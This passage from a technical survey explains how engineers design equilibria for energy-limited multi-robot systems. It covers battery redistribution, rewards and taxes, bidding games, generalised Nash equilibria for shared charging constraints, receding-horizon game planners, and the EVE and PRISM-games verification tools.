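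To turn a chosen outcome into an equilibrium, the designer has to compare two costs for each agent. Let $c_i$ be the energy that agent $i$ needs for its part in the outcome, $d_i$ the energy it needs for its cheapest profitable deviation, and $E$ the total energy available. If $d_i\le c_i$ for some agent, no redistribution helps, because an agent that can afford its part can also afford to deviate. If every agent has a profitable deviation and all of them cost more than the prescribed choices, a suitable redistribution exists exactly when

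$$\sum_i c_i\;\le\;E\;<\;\sum_i d_i .$$

The shares may be fractions of a unit. As in the game with a shared battery, too much energy can be as bad as too little. But there is no upper limit if at least one agent has no profitable deviation, because the designer can give that agent the surplus. In the two-robot game, this agent is A, which wins when its parcel arrives and can safely hold any amount of spare energy.

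To find out whether an unwanted equilibrium can be removed, a designer with $n$ agents only has to try $n$ redistributions, each of which gives all the energy to one agent. If an agent can't make a profitable deviation with all the energy in the system, it can't make one with less. Deciding whether a redistribution can remove a given equilibrium is NP-complete. Deciding whether one can create a given equilibrium is coNP-hard and in $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$. Neither result covers which other equilibria the redistribution creates or destroys, a question Harrenstein and colleagues leave to later work.

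In repeated games, the timing of energy use also matters. We can read one of their examples as two robots, at least one of which must always be on watch. The first robot uses 1 unit of energy per round on watch and the second uses 6, and both gain 3 per round of rest. If they start with 1 and 2 units, the first can watch for one round, but then it has 0 units and the second has 5, so neither can watch the next round. Moving one unit from the second robot to the first at the start solves this. The first robot watches for two rounds while the second charges from 1 to 7, then the second watches for one round, and the pattern repeats.

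Oualhadj and Troquard (2016), in *Rational Verification in Iterated Electric Boolean Games*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to check whether a finite-memory profile is an equilibrium of such a repeated game, and to decide whether redistributing the agents' budgets can make it one or stop it from being one. Each agent has its own budget but succeeds only if it meets its goal and no agent's energy ever falls below zero. In one example, player 2 controls a variable $q$ and wants it to be true in every round. Player 1 copies $q$ one round later, which uses 1 unit of energy if $q$ was true and gains 1 if it was false. Both players start with no energy. If player 2 always chose true, player 1 would keep copying and fall below zero in the third round, and both would lose. It is therefore an equilibrium for $q$ to stay false forever, even though player 2's own moves use no energy.

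Agents may also need different kinds of resources. *Individual Resource Games and Resource Redistributions* (Troquard, 2018) describes goods in linear logic, where using an item consumes it. In one example, Ann and Bernard are getting divorced. Ann owns an alarm clock and wants to bake bread for a year. Bernard owns a breadmaker and two years' supply of flour, and wants the clock. Each decides only whether to contribute what they own, and the likely equilibrium is that neither contributes anything, so neither gets what they want. An arbitrator can give Ann the breadmaker and half the flour, and Bernard the clock, so that both can meet their goals with their own property.

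### Rewards and taxes

The engineer can also leave the budgets alone and change the agents' payoffs. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, call this equilibrium design and extend their conference paper of 2019. The agents maximise a long-run average payoff, while an outside designer, the principal, has a temporal goal. The principal can add a reward $\kappa_i(s)\ge 0$ that agent $i$ receives whenever the play is in state $s$, as long as

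$$\sum_i\sum_s \kappa_i(s)\le\beta$$

for a fixed budget $\beta$. The principal can't change the states or the available moves. This is the main difference from mechanism design, the branch of economics in which the designer writes the rules of the game.

For example, two robots on a grid of six squares each shuttle between two opposite corners. Every move uses 1 unit and every arrival earns 3, so a round trip of four moves gives an average payoff of ½ per move. Each robot has two equally short routes, one through each of the two middle squares. In some equilibria both robots keep choosing the same middle square and repeatedly meet there. If the principal gives the first robot 1 extra unit for each arrival through a chosen middle square, its average payoff on that route rises to 1, and it settles on that route in every equilibrium. A similar reward steers the second robot through the other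 square.

The principal may want some equilibrium to meet its goal (weak implementation), or may want at least one equilibrium to exist and all of them to meet the goal (strong implementation). Both problems are PSPACE-complete for LTL goals. For GR(1) goals, weak implementation is NP-complete, and strong implementation is complete for $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm P}$, the class of problems that an NP procedure can solve if it can query an NP solver. Both problems are much easier than rational synthesis with LTL goals for the agents, because only the principal has a temporal goal. The algorithm guesses a reward scheme and the punishments, then looks for one suitable path. Trying every scheme would take far longer, since there are already 30,045,015 schemes with two agents, ten states and a budget of 10.

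The budget $\beta$ limits the list of prices, not the amount paid, so a reward on a state that recurs forever is paid forever. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design (Full Version)* (2024) instead subtracts each round's payments from the system's overall payoff. Its rewards can also depend on the history. Rewards that depend only on the current state can't always enforce a safety goal, because a single past violation doesn't affect future payments.

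The payoffs can also stand for energy. If the second robot on the grid used 2 units per move, its average payoff in equilibrium would be −½, and it would eventually run out of energy. Gutierrez and colleagues let the principal require a minimum payoff for the worst-off agent, which doesn't raise the complexity class. A minimum of zero rules out a steady loss, but the battery level could still dip below zero temporarily, so the engineer still has to check it along the whole play.

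Taxes work differently when agents have goals of their own. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extends a scheme that *Incentive Engineering for Boolean Games* (Endriss, Kraus and colleagues) proposed for games with a single round. Each agent puts meeting its LTL goal ahead of keeping its average cost low, so no tax can make it give up a goal that it can reach.

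A tax can still determine what an agent does when it would lose anyway. After two charges of the shared battery, a careful B loses whichever delivery it makes. Taxing B in every round after it makes its own delivery would give it a reason to make A's delivery instead. A single payment would not do this, because it would have no effect on a long-run average. After three charges B can win, so the same tax would not stop it from making its own delivery.

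Taxes can remove equilibria of the game without costs but can't create new ones. When moves are free, an agent gains by deviating only if it turns a loss into a win, and it would still gain from that under any tax. So if the principal only wants some equilibrium to meet its goal, it can do no better than to tax moves so that they all cost the same, then check whether any remaining equilibrium meets the goal. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

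Making every equilibrium meet the goal is harder, because the taxes have to give some agent a reason to leave each bad equilibrium. Hyland and colleagues draw these deviations as arrows between profiles. The principal can remove a finite set of bad profiles as equilibria exactly when there is a finite diagram that has an arrow out of each of them and moves by at least two agents in every cycle. If one agent made all the moves in a cycle, it would have to prefer each outcome to the one before, and so prefer an outcome to itself. Taxes that depend on the history can achieve more than fixed ones. Nobody has found an upper bound on the complexity of the general problem that matches the 2EXPTIME lower bound, and Hyland and colleagues conjecture that none exists.

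### Bidding for the next move

A's difficulty in the two-robot game is that B makes the last move. In a bidding game, an auction each turn decides who moves, so no agent owns a state. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) extends these games from two players to many. The highest bidder chooses the next state and divides its bid evenly among the other players. If A still had the larger budget when play reached state *b*, it could outbid B and make the delivery itself.

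These budgets are private, but spending from one adds to the others. A player's prospects therefore depend on how its rivals' money is divided as well as on their total. Suppose player 1 has 3 coins, its two rivals have 8 between them, and player 1 needs to win one of the first two auctions. If each rival has 4 coins, one of them bids 4 and wins, paying 2 coins to each of the other players. Player 1 then has 5 coins, but the other rival has 6 and can win the second auction. If one rival instead has all 8 coins and bids 4, the rivals are left with 4 and 2 coins, and player 1 wins the second auction with its 5.

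With a fixed order for breaking ties and rounding payments in each state, a deterministic Nash equilibrium always exists for win-or-lose objectives, which isn't true of simultaneous-move games in general. Deciding which of two coalitions can win is PSPACE-hard even for reachability goals and small budgets. In scheduling, an engineer can build a separate strategy for each objective, give each strategy a budget, and let them bid for control while the system runs. If one target moves, only the strategy for that target has to change.

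### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What it changes | Authority it requires | Information it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private batteries | who can spend which energy | control over the hardware | how much energy each move uses |
| Offers | starting budgets | someone to carry out the transfers | the agents must know one another's goals and budgets |
| Redistribution | starting budgets | control over all the batteries, once | every agent's goal and the cost of its deviations |
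| Rewards | payoffs | the ability to pay in every round | the whole game, including the agents' payoffs |
| Taxes | secondary costs | the power to collect in every round | every agent's goal and a record of all actions |
| Auctions | who moves next | control over every turn | budgets and bids |

For the two robots, the simplest remedy is to give them separate batteries and put 1 unit in B's. The engineer does this once, and nobody has to supervise the robots afterwards. But it works only if B's own delivery uses more than 1 unit. Taxes and rewards need continuous monitoring, and they have to consist of something the agents value.

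Some recent methods let the planner learn from how agents respond to incentives. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), a planner announces an incentive for each agent, which can be a reward or a tax. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) treats systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The planner estimates the agents' preferences from their noisy responses. It adds small random changes to the incentives to keep the responses informative, and shrinks these changes over time. The resulting equilibrium converges to the social optimum. These methods suit agents that adjust gradually to a price. The planner would probably learn much less from a robot that either delivers its parcel or doesn't, because a small change in the price usually wouldn't change its behaviour.

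## Shared constraints in robot motion planning

In the games so far, each agent picks one of a few edges at a time. A real robot also sets its speed, steering angle and charging power, which can take any value in a range. Engineers who plan such motions use an equilibrium concept whose definition includes the shared limit, and they compute the equilibrium with calculus instead of a graph search. The computation is often fast enough to repeat several times a second on a moving vehicle, but it guarantees less than synthesis does.

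### Choices that limit one another

Let robot $i$ choose a vector of real numbers $x_i$, write $x_{-i}$ for the choices of the other robots, and let $J_i(x_i,x_{-i})$ be the cost that robot $i$ wants to keep low. A shared constraint $g(x)\le 0$ limits everyone's choices together. A joint choice $x^*$ that satisfies the constraint is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every robot $i$,

$$J_i(x_i^*,x_{-i}^*)\;\le\;J_i(x_i,x_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for all } x_i \text{ with } g(x_i,x_{-i}^*)\le 0 .$$

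When agents share a constraint, each agent's options depend on what the others choose, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium they are the same whatever the others do. A deviation counts only if it respects the shared limit, much as a careful agent's deviation counts only if it never exhausts the store. *NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2025) gives the examples of drivers on the same roads, wireless systems that share bandwidth, and energy producers that share transmission lines.

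The idea comes from economics. Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* introduced it in 1952 for social systems in which what each agent may do is restricted by the actions of all the others. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, illustrate it with a supermarket shopper. What she can afford depends on her wages and on prices, which depend on what everyone else does. Debreu proved that an equilibrium exists if the sets of options are bounded, closed and convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points), the payoffs are continuous and well behaved in each agent's own choice, the available options change continuously with the others' choices, and each agent always has at least one option available. Arrow and Debreu then used the theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

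*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) added a gradient method for finding the equilibrium and conditions under which it is unique. When robots share a constraint, however, the equilibrium is unique only after someone has specified how they divide the burden of satisfying that constraint.

### Ten units of power for two robots

Suppose a charging station can supply 10 units of power. Robot 1 wants 8 units and robot 2 wants 6, and each robot's cost is the square of the difference between what it wants and what it gets:

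$$J_1=(x_1-8)^2,\qquad J_2=(x_2-6)^2,\qquad x_1+x_2\le 10,\qquad x_1,x_2\ge 0 .$$

Robot 1's best choice is 8 units if robot 2 leaves that much, and otherwise whatever robot 2 leaves. The same rule applies to robot 2, with 6 units. Without the limit they would take 14 units in total, so under it at least one robot falls short and would take any power left over. In equilibrium they therefore use all 10 units. Neither takes more than it would without the limit, so $x_1\le 8$ and $x_2\le 6$, and because the total is 10, $x_2\le 6$ means that $x_1\ge 4$. The equilibria are exactly the splits from $(4,6)$ to $(8,2)$. At $(8,2)$ robot 2 would do better with 4 more units, but it can't have them while robot 1 is using 8.

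To tell these equilibria apart, we can ask how much each robot would give for a little more power. Calculus answers this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$, which is the rate at which robot $i$'s cost would fall if the limit rose. At a best choice on the limit, the derivative of $J_i+\lambda_i(x_1+x_2-10)$ with respect to $x_i$ is zero:

$$2(x_1-8)+\lambda_1=0,\qquad 2(x_2-6)+\lambda_2=0 .$$

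If the robots left some power unused, both multipliers would have to be zero. Together, these requirements are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. They give $\lambda_1=0$ and $\lambda_2=8$ at $(8,2)$, and $\lambda_1=8$ and $\lambda_2=0$ at $(4,6)$.

A variational equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium in which all the robots have the same multiplier for the shared constraint. With $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\lambda$, the equations become $x_1=8-\lambda/2$ and $x_2=6-\lambda/2$. The two amounts must add up to 10, so

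$$14-\lambda=10,\qquad \lambda=4,\qquad (x_1,x_2)=(6,4).$$

We can read the multiplier as a price. If the station had no limit but charged 4 per unit, robot 1 would minimise $(x_1-8)^2+4x_1$ and choose 6 units, and robot 2 would choose 4. The name comes from a variational inequality, which requires $F(x^*)\cdot(x-x^*)\ge 0$ for every joint choice $x$ within the limit, where $F$ lists the derivatives of each robot's cost with respect to its own choice. At $(6,4)$ both derivatives are $-4$, so the left side is $-4(x_1+x_2-10)$, which is never negative within the limit.

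### Is a common price fair?

Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, interprets the multipliers as prices that an administrator charges for the resource. The administrator can charge users different prices only if it can tell them apart, so only the common price makes sense when users are anonymous. Kulkarni also proves that if each user's benefit depends only on its own share, the variational equilibrium maximises the total benefit, while other generalised equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient. In the charging game, the total cost is 8 at $(6,4)$ and 16 at either end of the range. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also describes variational equilibria as fairer and more socially stable.

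Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, object that a common price is fair only if the agents' costs are in comparable units. Tripling robot 1's cost to $3(x_1-8)^2$ doesn't change its best choices, so the set of equilibria stays the same. But the common price now requires $6(8-x_1)=2(6-x_2)$, which moves the split to $(7,3)$ with price 6. In their own game, where two electric vehicles share one unit of charge, the same tripling moves the split from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to about $(0.659, 0.341)$.

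This shift is reasonable if robot 1's task really is three times as urgent, but not if robot 1's owner used a different unit or exaggerated. The owner could also get 7 units by claiming that robot 1 wants 10.

Hall and colleagues propose that the engineer openly choose a fairness criterion and then look for the equilibrium that best meets it. In the table, we apply several criteria to the charging game. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the robots' savings, which we measure here against no charging at all.

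| Criterion | Original costs | Robot 1's cost tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Common price | (6, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Lowest total cost | (6, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Lowest cost for the worse-off robot | (6, 4) | (6.54, 3.46) |
| Nash bargaining | (5.48, 4.52) | (5.48, 4.52) |

Only Nash bargaining is unaffected by the scale of each robot's savings, because tripling one robot's savings triples the product for every split, so the same split still maximizes it. The result still depends on each robot's reported demand for power.

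The first two rows agree because neither robot's cost depends on the other's share. In the electric-vehicle game, each car also pays an electricity price that rises with total demand, and the common-price equilibrium no longer has the lowest total cost. The common price is a sensible default for one operator who measures all the costs in the same way. When several owners report their own costs, it gives each of them a reason to overstate those costs.

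Sometimes the engineer wants unequal prices. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, simulate a person and a robot who carry a three-metre load. They have to keep their distance from each other nearly constant and keep the load clear of obstacles. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 divides the responsibility:

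$$\lambda_{\text{human}}=\alpha\lambda,\qquad \lambda_{\text{robot}}=(1-\alpha)\lambda .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the person and the robot face the same price. With $\alpha=0.05$, the person walks straight to the goal and the robot takes a longer route to make way. When there is an obstacle, the equal-price solution requires a path that Pustilnik and Borrelli judge no person could follow reliably in real time. If robot 1 takes the person's place in the charging game, the same rule gives $x_1=8-4\alpha$, so varying $\alpha$ produces every equilibrium except the two end points, where one robot's price is zero.

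### Planning in a loop

A moving robot must make a sequence of choices, and its information changes as it moves. A receding-horizon game planner therefore repeatedly solves a game over a short time horizon.

1. It measures the positions and speeds of all the robots.
2. It predicts how they could move over the next $T$ steps, using a model of each robot's motion. It also sets up each robot's cost and the shared constraints, such as a minimum distance between any two robots.
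3. It solves the optimality conditions of all the robots together, which gives one trajectory for each robot.
4. Its own robot carries out the first step of its trajectory. The planner discards the rest and starts again.

Older planners first predict where other agents will go and then treat them as moving obstacles. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) points out that this ignores how those agents react and can lead to the "frozen robot" problem, in which the planner finds every path unsafe. A car that wants to merge into dense traffic may wait forever for a gap, even though the other drivers would make room. Controller synthesis can fail for a similar reason.

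Another option is to let one robot lead and the others respond. Le Cleac'h and colleagues show that a leader whose cost depends only on its own motion ignores the risk of collision. In their example, a slow car cuts in front of a fast one, which has to brake. They prefer a Nash equilibrium because it treats all the cars alike.

*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2019) introduced iLQGames, which starts from a guess at the trajectories and approximates the game near them with a simpler one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It solves the simpler game backwards from the last step, simulates the result to get new trajectories, and repeats. According to *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), the computing time per iteration of such methods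 grows with the cube of the number of players but only linearly with the horizon. Collision avoidance usually enters as a large penalty in the cost, so the planner may choose a shorter path that is slightly less safe.

ALGAMES handles collisions as real constraints. It uses Newton's method to find trajectories at which the optimality conditions of all the players hold, and then adjusts the multiplier $\lambda_k$ of each constraint $C_k\le 0$:

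$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_k+\rho_k C_k\bigr),\qquad \rho_k>0 .$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ of a constraint rises as long as the trajectories violate the constraint. With a multiplier of zero, the two charging robots would request 14 units, 4 too many, and the multiplier would rise until they requested only 10. ALGAMES uses the same $\lambda_k$ for all players, so it looks for a variational equilibrium. It solved a merge of three cars in 90 milliseconds, a third of the time iLQGames needed. In a receding-horizon loop, it updated the plan more than 60 times a second, presumably because the previous plan is a good first guess for the next.

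### Experiments with vehicles and chargers

In *PDO-Split*, Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) raced eight miniature cars on a closed track. In every planning cycle, their solver took less than 200 milliseconds to compute trajectories for all the cars over the next 20 steps, subject to track limits and collision constraints. Each car then followed its trajectory with its own controller, which updated 100 times a second. The cars blocked and overtook one another, and none left the track or broke the safety distance.

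The speed comes from splitting a matrix. Newton's method needs the matrix of derivatives that describes how every robot's optimality conditions respond to every variable. Zhang and colleagues write it as $S+A$. The symmetric part $S$ captures what the robots' interests have in common, and the antisymmetric part $A$ captures their conflict. If $R$ is the current error in the optimality conditions, the solver finds the correction $\Delta$ by repeating

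$$S\,\Delta^{(j+1)}=-R-A\,\Delta^{(j)} .$$

The method factorises $S$ once and reuses the result in every iteration, which takes much less computation than solving with the full matrix. The iteration converges if every eigenvalue of $S^{-1}A$ has absolute value below 1. An upper bound on these absolute values averaged $2.2\times10^{-4}$ in simulated races and $4.3\times10^{-8}$ in simulated merges of six cars.

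Such small numbers mean the robots nearly optimised one common objective, even in the races, so these games are a mild test of conflicting interests. The experiment shows that the computation is fast enough for real vehicles. Because one program planned for all eight cars, the experiment does not show that cars with separately written software would reach the same equilibrium.

Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, return to graphs. Before planning starts, a program builds a graph for each robot, in which every edge is a one-second motion the robot can perform. An outer search extends a joint trajectory step by step. After each step, an inner search checks whether any robot could have reached its current state in the same number of steps at a lower cost, with the other trajectories unchanged. If so, the outer search drops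 that branch. This never discards an equilibrium, because every initial part of an equilibrium trajectory passes the test.

The search returns the equilibrium that minimizes an overall objective, which has the same role as the system objective in cooperative rational synthesis. In a race between two robots, the weights in this objective determined which robot took the inside line at the last turn and won. But robot 1 stayed behind at the first turn even when the weights gave it priority, because the graph contained no equilibrium in which it overtook there.

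On an open map with 7,560 states for each robot, the search took 4.7 seconds for two robots with distant goals and 178.5 seconds for three. One case with three robots on a racetrack took almost nine minutes. The joint graph grows exponentially with the number of robots, so this method is better suited to planning in advance than to planning while the robots are moving.

Joint planning can handle more robots in less time. *CUDA MPC* (2026) tests a solver that runs on a graphics processor and centrally controls ten agents with a horizon of 100 steps. The solver took 28 milliseconds on average and avoided collisions. A conventional solver took about 4.5 seconds to find a feasible plan, and another fast solver produced a deadlock when its penalties were large enough to prevent collisions. The race involved a different task and different hardware, so these times don't show how much slower a game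 planner is on the same problem.

Equilibria can also perform worse than full cooperation. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) measures this loss by comparing the total cost at an equilibrium of self-interested vehicles with the lowest total cost under full cooperation, and proves a bound on it. For the two charging robots, the ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest cost is 1 at $(6,4)$ and 2 at $(4,6)$ or $(8,2)$.

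Most of these studies concern shared space, but *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates two, four or six robots sharing one or two charging stations. Each robot went to charge when its battery fell to 25 percent and stayed until it was full. Mean waits ranged from about 20 minutes for two robots with small batteries to 487 minutes for six robots with batteries twice the size. The larger batteries didn't help, because each robot then occupied the charger for longer. With two faster stations, fleets of four and six waited only about 3 to 21 minutes. The robots followed a fixed dispatch rule and had no goals of their own, so the study doesn't test an equilibrium, but it does show how large the delays are that a charging rule would need to reduce.

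### Local solutions and exact ones

The KKT conditions only test small changes. That is enough if every robot's cost and set of options are convex, as in the charging game. Collision avoidance isn't convex, since paths to the left and right of an obstacle may both be safe while the path halfway between them hits it. A planner that starts with a path on the left may find the best path on that side without ever comparing it with paths on the right. The result is a local equilibrium, in which no robot gains by a small change to its trajectory, although one might gain by going round the other side. iLQGames, ALGAMES and PDO-Split all search for local equilibria.

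Engle and colleagues avoid this problem on their graph, but their guarantee is also limited because the inner search tests only deviations that end in the same state at the same time. It misses cases where a robot would do better to finish elsewhere. Temporal-logic synthesis tests every deviation that the arena allows. Its guarantee is exact for the model, but the model has to be small enough to search and may leave out much of the robot's real motion.

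The two approaches also define strategies differently. In most trajectory games, a robot's strategy is a fixed sequence of controls, and if one robot deviates, the others' sequences don't change. No robot can threaten to respond, so these games have no counterpart to the courier's promise to stop deliveries if the sweeper goes to *bay*. Replanning lets the robots react, but it doesn't make the complete run an equilibrium, because the path they follow consists of the first steps of many plans, each of which is an equilibrium only of its own short game.

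Robots that expect different equilibria, like the drivers at the car park entrance, can also exceed the shared limit. If robot 1 expects $(8,2)$ and robot 2 expects $(4,6)$, robot 1 draws 8 units and robot 2 draws 6, for a total of 14 from a station that supplies 10. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which two robots choose between two charging bays without knowing each other's choice. Robots that can exchange messages can compute an equilibrium together. The method in *Fully Distributed GNE Algorithms for Multi-Robot Placement without Consensus on Multipliers* (2026) does this without requiring the robots to agree on a common multiplier for the shared limit.

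Checking constraints only at fixed time steps can also miss violations, because two robots may be far enough apart at both ends of a step but too close in between. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) simulated three robots crossing hallways with two choke points while staying within communication range. The robots also kept the required distances between time steps, in some cases only narrowly.

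### What each approach can express about resources

Trajectory games describe quantities easily. Let $b_0$ be the initial level of a shared battery and $B$ its capacity, and let robot $i$ add $c^i_s$ units and use $u^i_s$ units in step $s$. The planner then needs one pair of inequalities per step:

$$0\;\le\;b_0+\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\sum_i\bigl(c^i_s-u^i_s\bigr)\;\le\;B,\qquad t=1,\dots,T .$$

The amounts needn't be whole numbers. Five stores over 20 steps add 100 such pairs, whereas five stores of capacity 100 multiply the states of the unfolded arena by more than 10 billion. In this form, $B$ is a strict upper bound.

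Temporal logic is better for describing tasks. Requirements such as "deliver infinitely often" and "if alarms keep coming, so do resets" concern the whole future, which a plan of 20 steps can't cover. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has already delivered its parcel, are also hard to represent in a method that relies on small changes.

| | Receding-horizon game | Temporal-logic synthesis |
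|---|---|---|
| Choices | speeds, angles, amounts of power | edges of a finite graph |
| Time covered | a fixed number of steps | the whole infinite play |
| Deviations excluded | usually small changes to one trajectory | every other strategy of one agent |
| Resources | real-valued limits at each step | whole-number levels along the entire play |
| Main obstacle to scaling | many robots in close contact | number of states and length of formulas |

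The fixed horizon matters most for batteries. The inspection robot in the earlier example works alone and needs 20 units to get from the work site back to the charger. If its plan ends on arrival at the site, the robot has no reason to charge for the way back and may arrive with an empty battery, in which case the next planning problem has no solution.

Control engineers prevent this with a terminal condition, which restricts the states in which a plan may end. In *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty*, Patra, Jain and Hota (2026) use one for agents with linear dynamics and shared constraints, and also tighten the constraints to leave room for disturbances. They prove that if the first game has a solution, so does every later one, for any disturbances within known bounds. The agents also settle close to a variational equilibrium.

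Synthesis provides a suitable terminal condition for the inspection robot. If every plan must end with at least as much energy as the credit threshold for its final state, the robot can always get back to the charger, however short its planning horizon.

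## Software tools and the step from model to robot

An engineer can use an equilibrium only if a program can compute it for a model of useful size. Two research tools cover many of the games in the earlier sections. EVE handles LTL goals in systems without chance, and PRISM-games handles probabilities and simultaneous moves. Neither has built-in support for a shared store, so the engineer has to include the battery level in the model's states.

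### EVE and parity games

EVE, which Gutierrez and colleagues described in 2020, takes a short program as input instead of a graph. Each agent is a module that controls some true-or-false variables. Its commands have the form "if this condition holds, set these variables to these values", and when several commands apply, the agent chooses one. A robot's position on a 4 × 4 grid takes four such variables. The engineer adds an LTL goal for each agent and a formula for the system objective. EVE expands the modules into an explicit graph of states. It then turns each agent's goal into a deterministic parity automaton, as in controller synthesis, and combines the graph and all the automata into one product. Finally, it runs the usual search for an equilibrium, solving one parity game for each agent and then trying the possible sets of winners.

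EVE can determine whether an equilibrium exists and whether some or every equilibrium satisfies the system objective. It can also construct the strategies. The table gives 2020 running times, in seconds, on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory.

| System | Agents | States | Edges | Any equilibrium? | Some equilibrium meets the objective? | Every equilibrium meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
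| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.6 | 633.7 | 336.4 |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| Replica control | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 166.6 | 486.0 | 746.6 |
| Robots on a 7 × 7 grid (average) | 2 | 228 | 994 | 17.7 | 48.9 | not tested |

In the gossip system, servers that hold copies of the same data alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. In replica control, agents queue to change a data item while the others vote on each request. The gossip system with eight servers has 256 states, yet EVE took 78 minutes to check whether it has an equilibrium. Each additional agent doubles the number of possible sets of winners and adds another automaton to the product.

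Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and want to swap places. They have to move at every step, and the engineer wants them never to collide. Whether a safe equilibrium exists depends on where the robots can wait. In one 4 × 4 layout, the first robot can move back and forth between two free squares until the other has passed. The second robot has no such place, so no equilibrium lets both arrive without a collision. A layout with a waiting place for each robot has such an equilibrium.

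Most of the running time goes into building the parity game, so the faster November 2026 algorithm for solving such games would save little time here.

Gutierrez and colleagues also compared EVE with two older tools, PRALINE and MCMAS. With five gossiping servers, EVE took 36 seconds to decide whether some equilibrium meets the objective, while the other two failed to decide within two hours. In a test with three agents, EVE found an equilibrium where the other two found none. The answers differ because EVE lets a strategy depend on the other agents' actions, while PRALINE and MCMAS let it depend only on the resulting states, so all three answers were correct. A robot that can observe the others' positions but not the commands they executed may therefore be unable to carry out a strategy from EVE.

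### PRISM-games and moves that can fail

PRISM-games extends PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems. In 2020, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added simultaneous moves and Nash equilibria in *PRISM-games 3.0*. Version 3.2 was available for download in March 2025.

In every state, the program solves a small table game, with a row for each action of the first agent and a column for each action of the second. If the agents are opponents, it solves the table by linear programming. If each has its own goal, it finds all the equilibria of the table and picks the one with the highest total payoff. For a goal with a deadline, the program works backwards from the last step; otherwise it repeats the calculation until the values settle. The resulting strategy profile is subgame-perfect, but without a deadline it may be only approximately so, meaning an agent could still gain up to a small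 $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

Maximising the total differs from meeting a system objective. In the two-robot game, exactly one robot succeeds whichever delivery B makes, so both outcomes have a total of 1 and maximising the total does not favour delivering A's parcel.

In PRISM's *Robot Coordination*, a case study on the project's website, two robots again cross a square grid from opposite corners. Because of an obstacle, a robot that tries to move north-west has some probability of moving north or west instead. An engineer can calculate how likely the first robot is to arrive if the second tries to stop it, or look for an equilibrium in which both want to arrive. For a 20 × 20 grid, modelled with 159,202 states, Kwiatkowska and colleagues completed the first calculation in 115 seconds and the second in 18 minutes. They point out that the time depends strongly on the number of choices in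 each state, which sets the size of the table games. A radio protocol model with 3.3 million states took 52 minutes.

The case study also shows that a model can make a design look better than it is. The robots do better on grids with an even number of squares per side, because they tend to "jump over each other" instead of landing on the same square. The model counts a crash only when both robots are on the same square at the end of a step. Two real robots that swap squares along the same diagonal would meet in the middle, so the engineer has to count a swap as a crash too.

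On odd grids with a tight deadline, the equilibrium with the highest total can be unequal. One robot takes the diagonal, while the other takes a detour and is less likely to arrive in time. An owner whose robot always takes the detour may reject the recommendation.

Version 3.0 divides the agents into two coalitions. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends the method to more than two, and uses an investment game to show why the extra coalitions matter. Each month, three players decide how much of their capital to put into a common pot, which grows by a factor $f$ before they share it equally. If they act separately, nobody invests when $f\le 2$, and all three invest all their capital when $f=3$. If the second and third players form a coalition, they invest at lower values of $f$, because together they keep two thirds of what the pot returns. The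 first player then profits from their investment and has no incentive to invest in the last month.

### The battery as part of the state

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a radio channel shared by two users as an example of a limited resource. At each step, a user transmits or waits, and simultaneous transmissions can interfere. Each user has its own energy level, which ranges from 0 to a maximum, and can transmit only if that level is above zero. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a small version in which each user has energy for one transmission, and the label of each state records who has already sent a message and who still has energy.

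An engineer can model a shared battery in the same way, with one level variable in a module that belongs to no agent. In EVE, which has only true-or-false variables, a level from 0 to 100 takes seven of them. PRISM-games can also add up energy use as a "reward", but it evaluates rewards as expected totals. The battery can still go flat in individual runs even when the expected total is acceptable.

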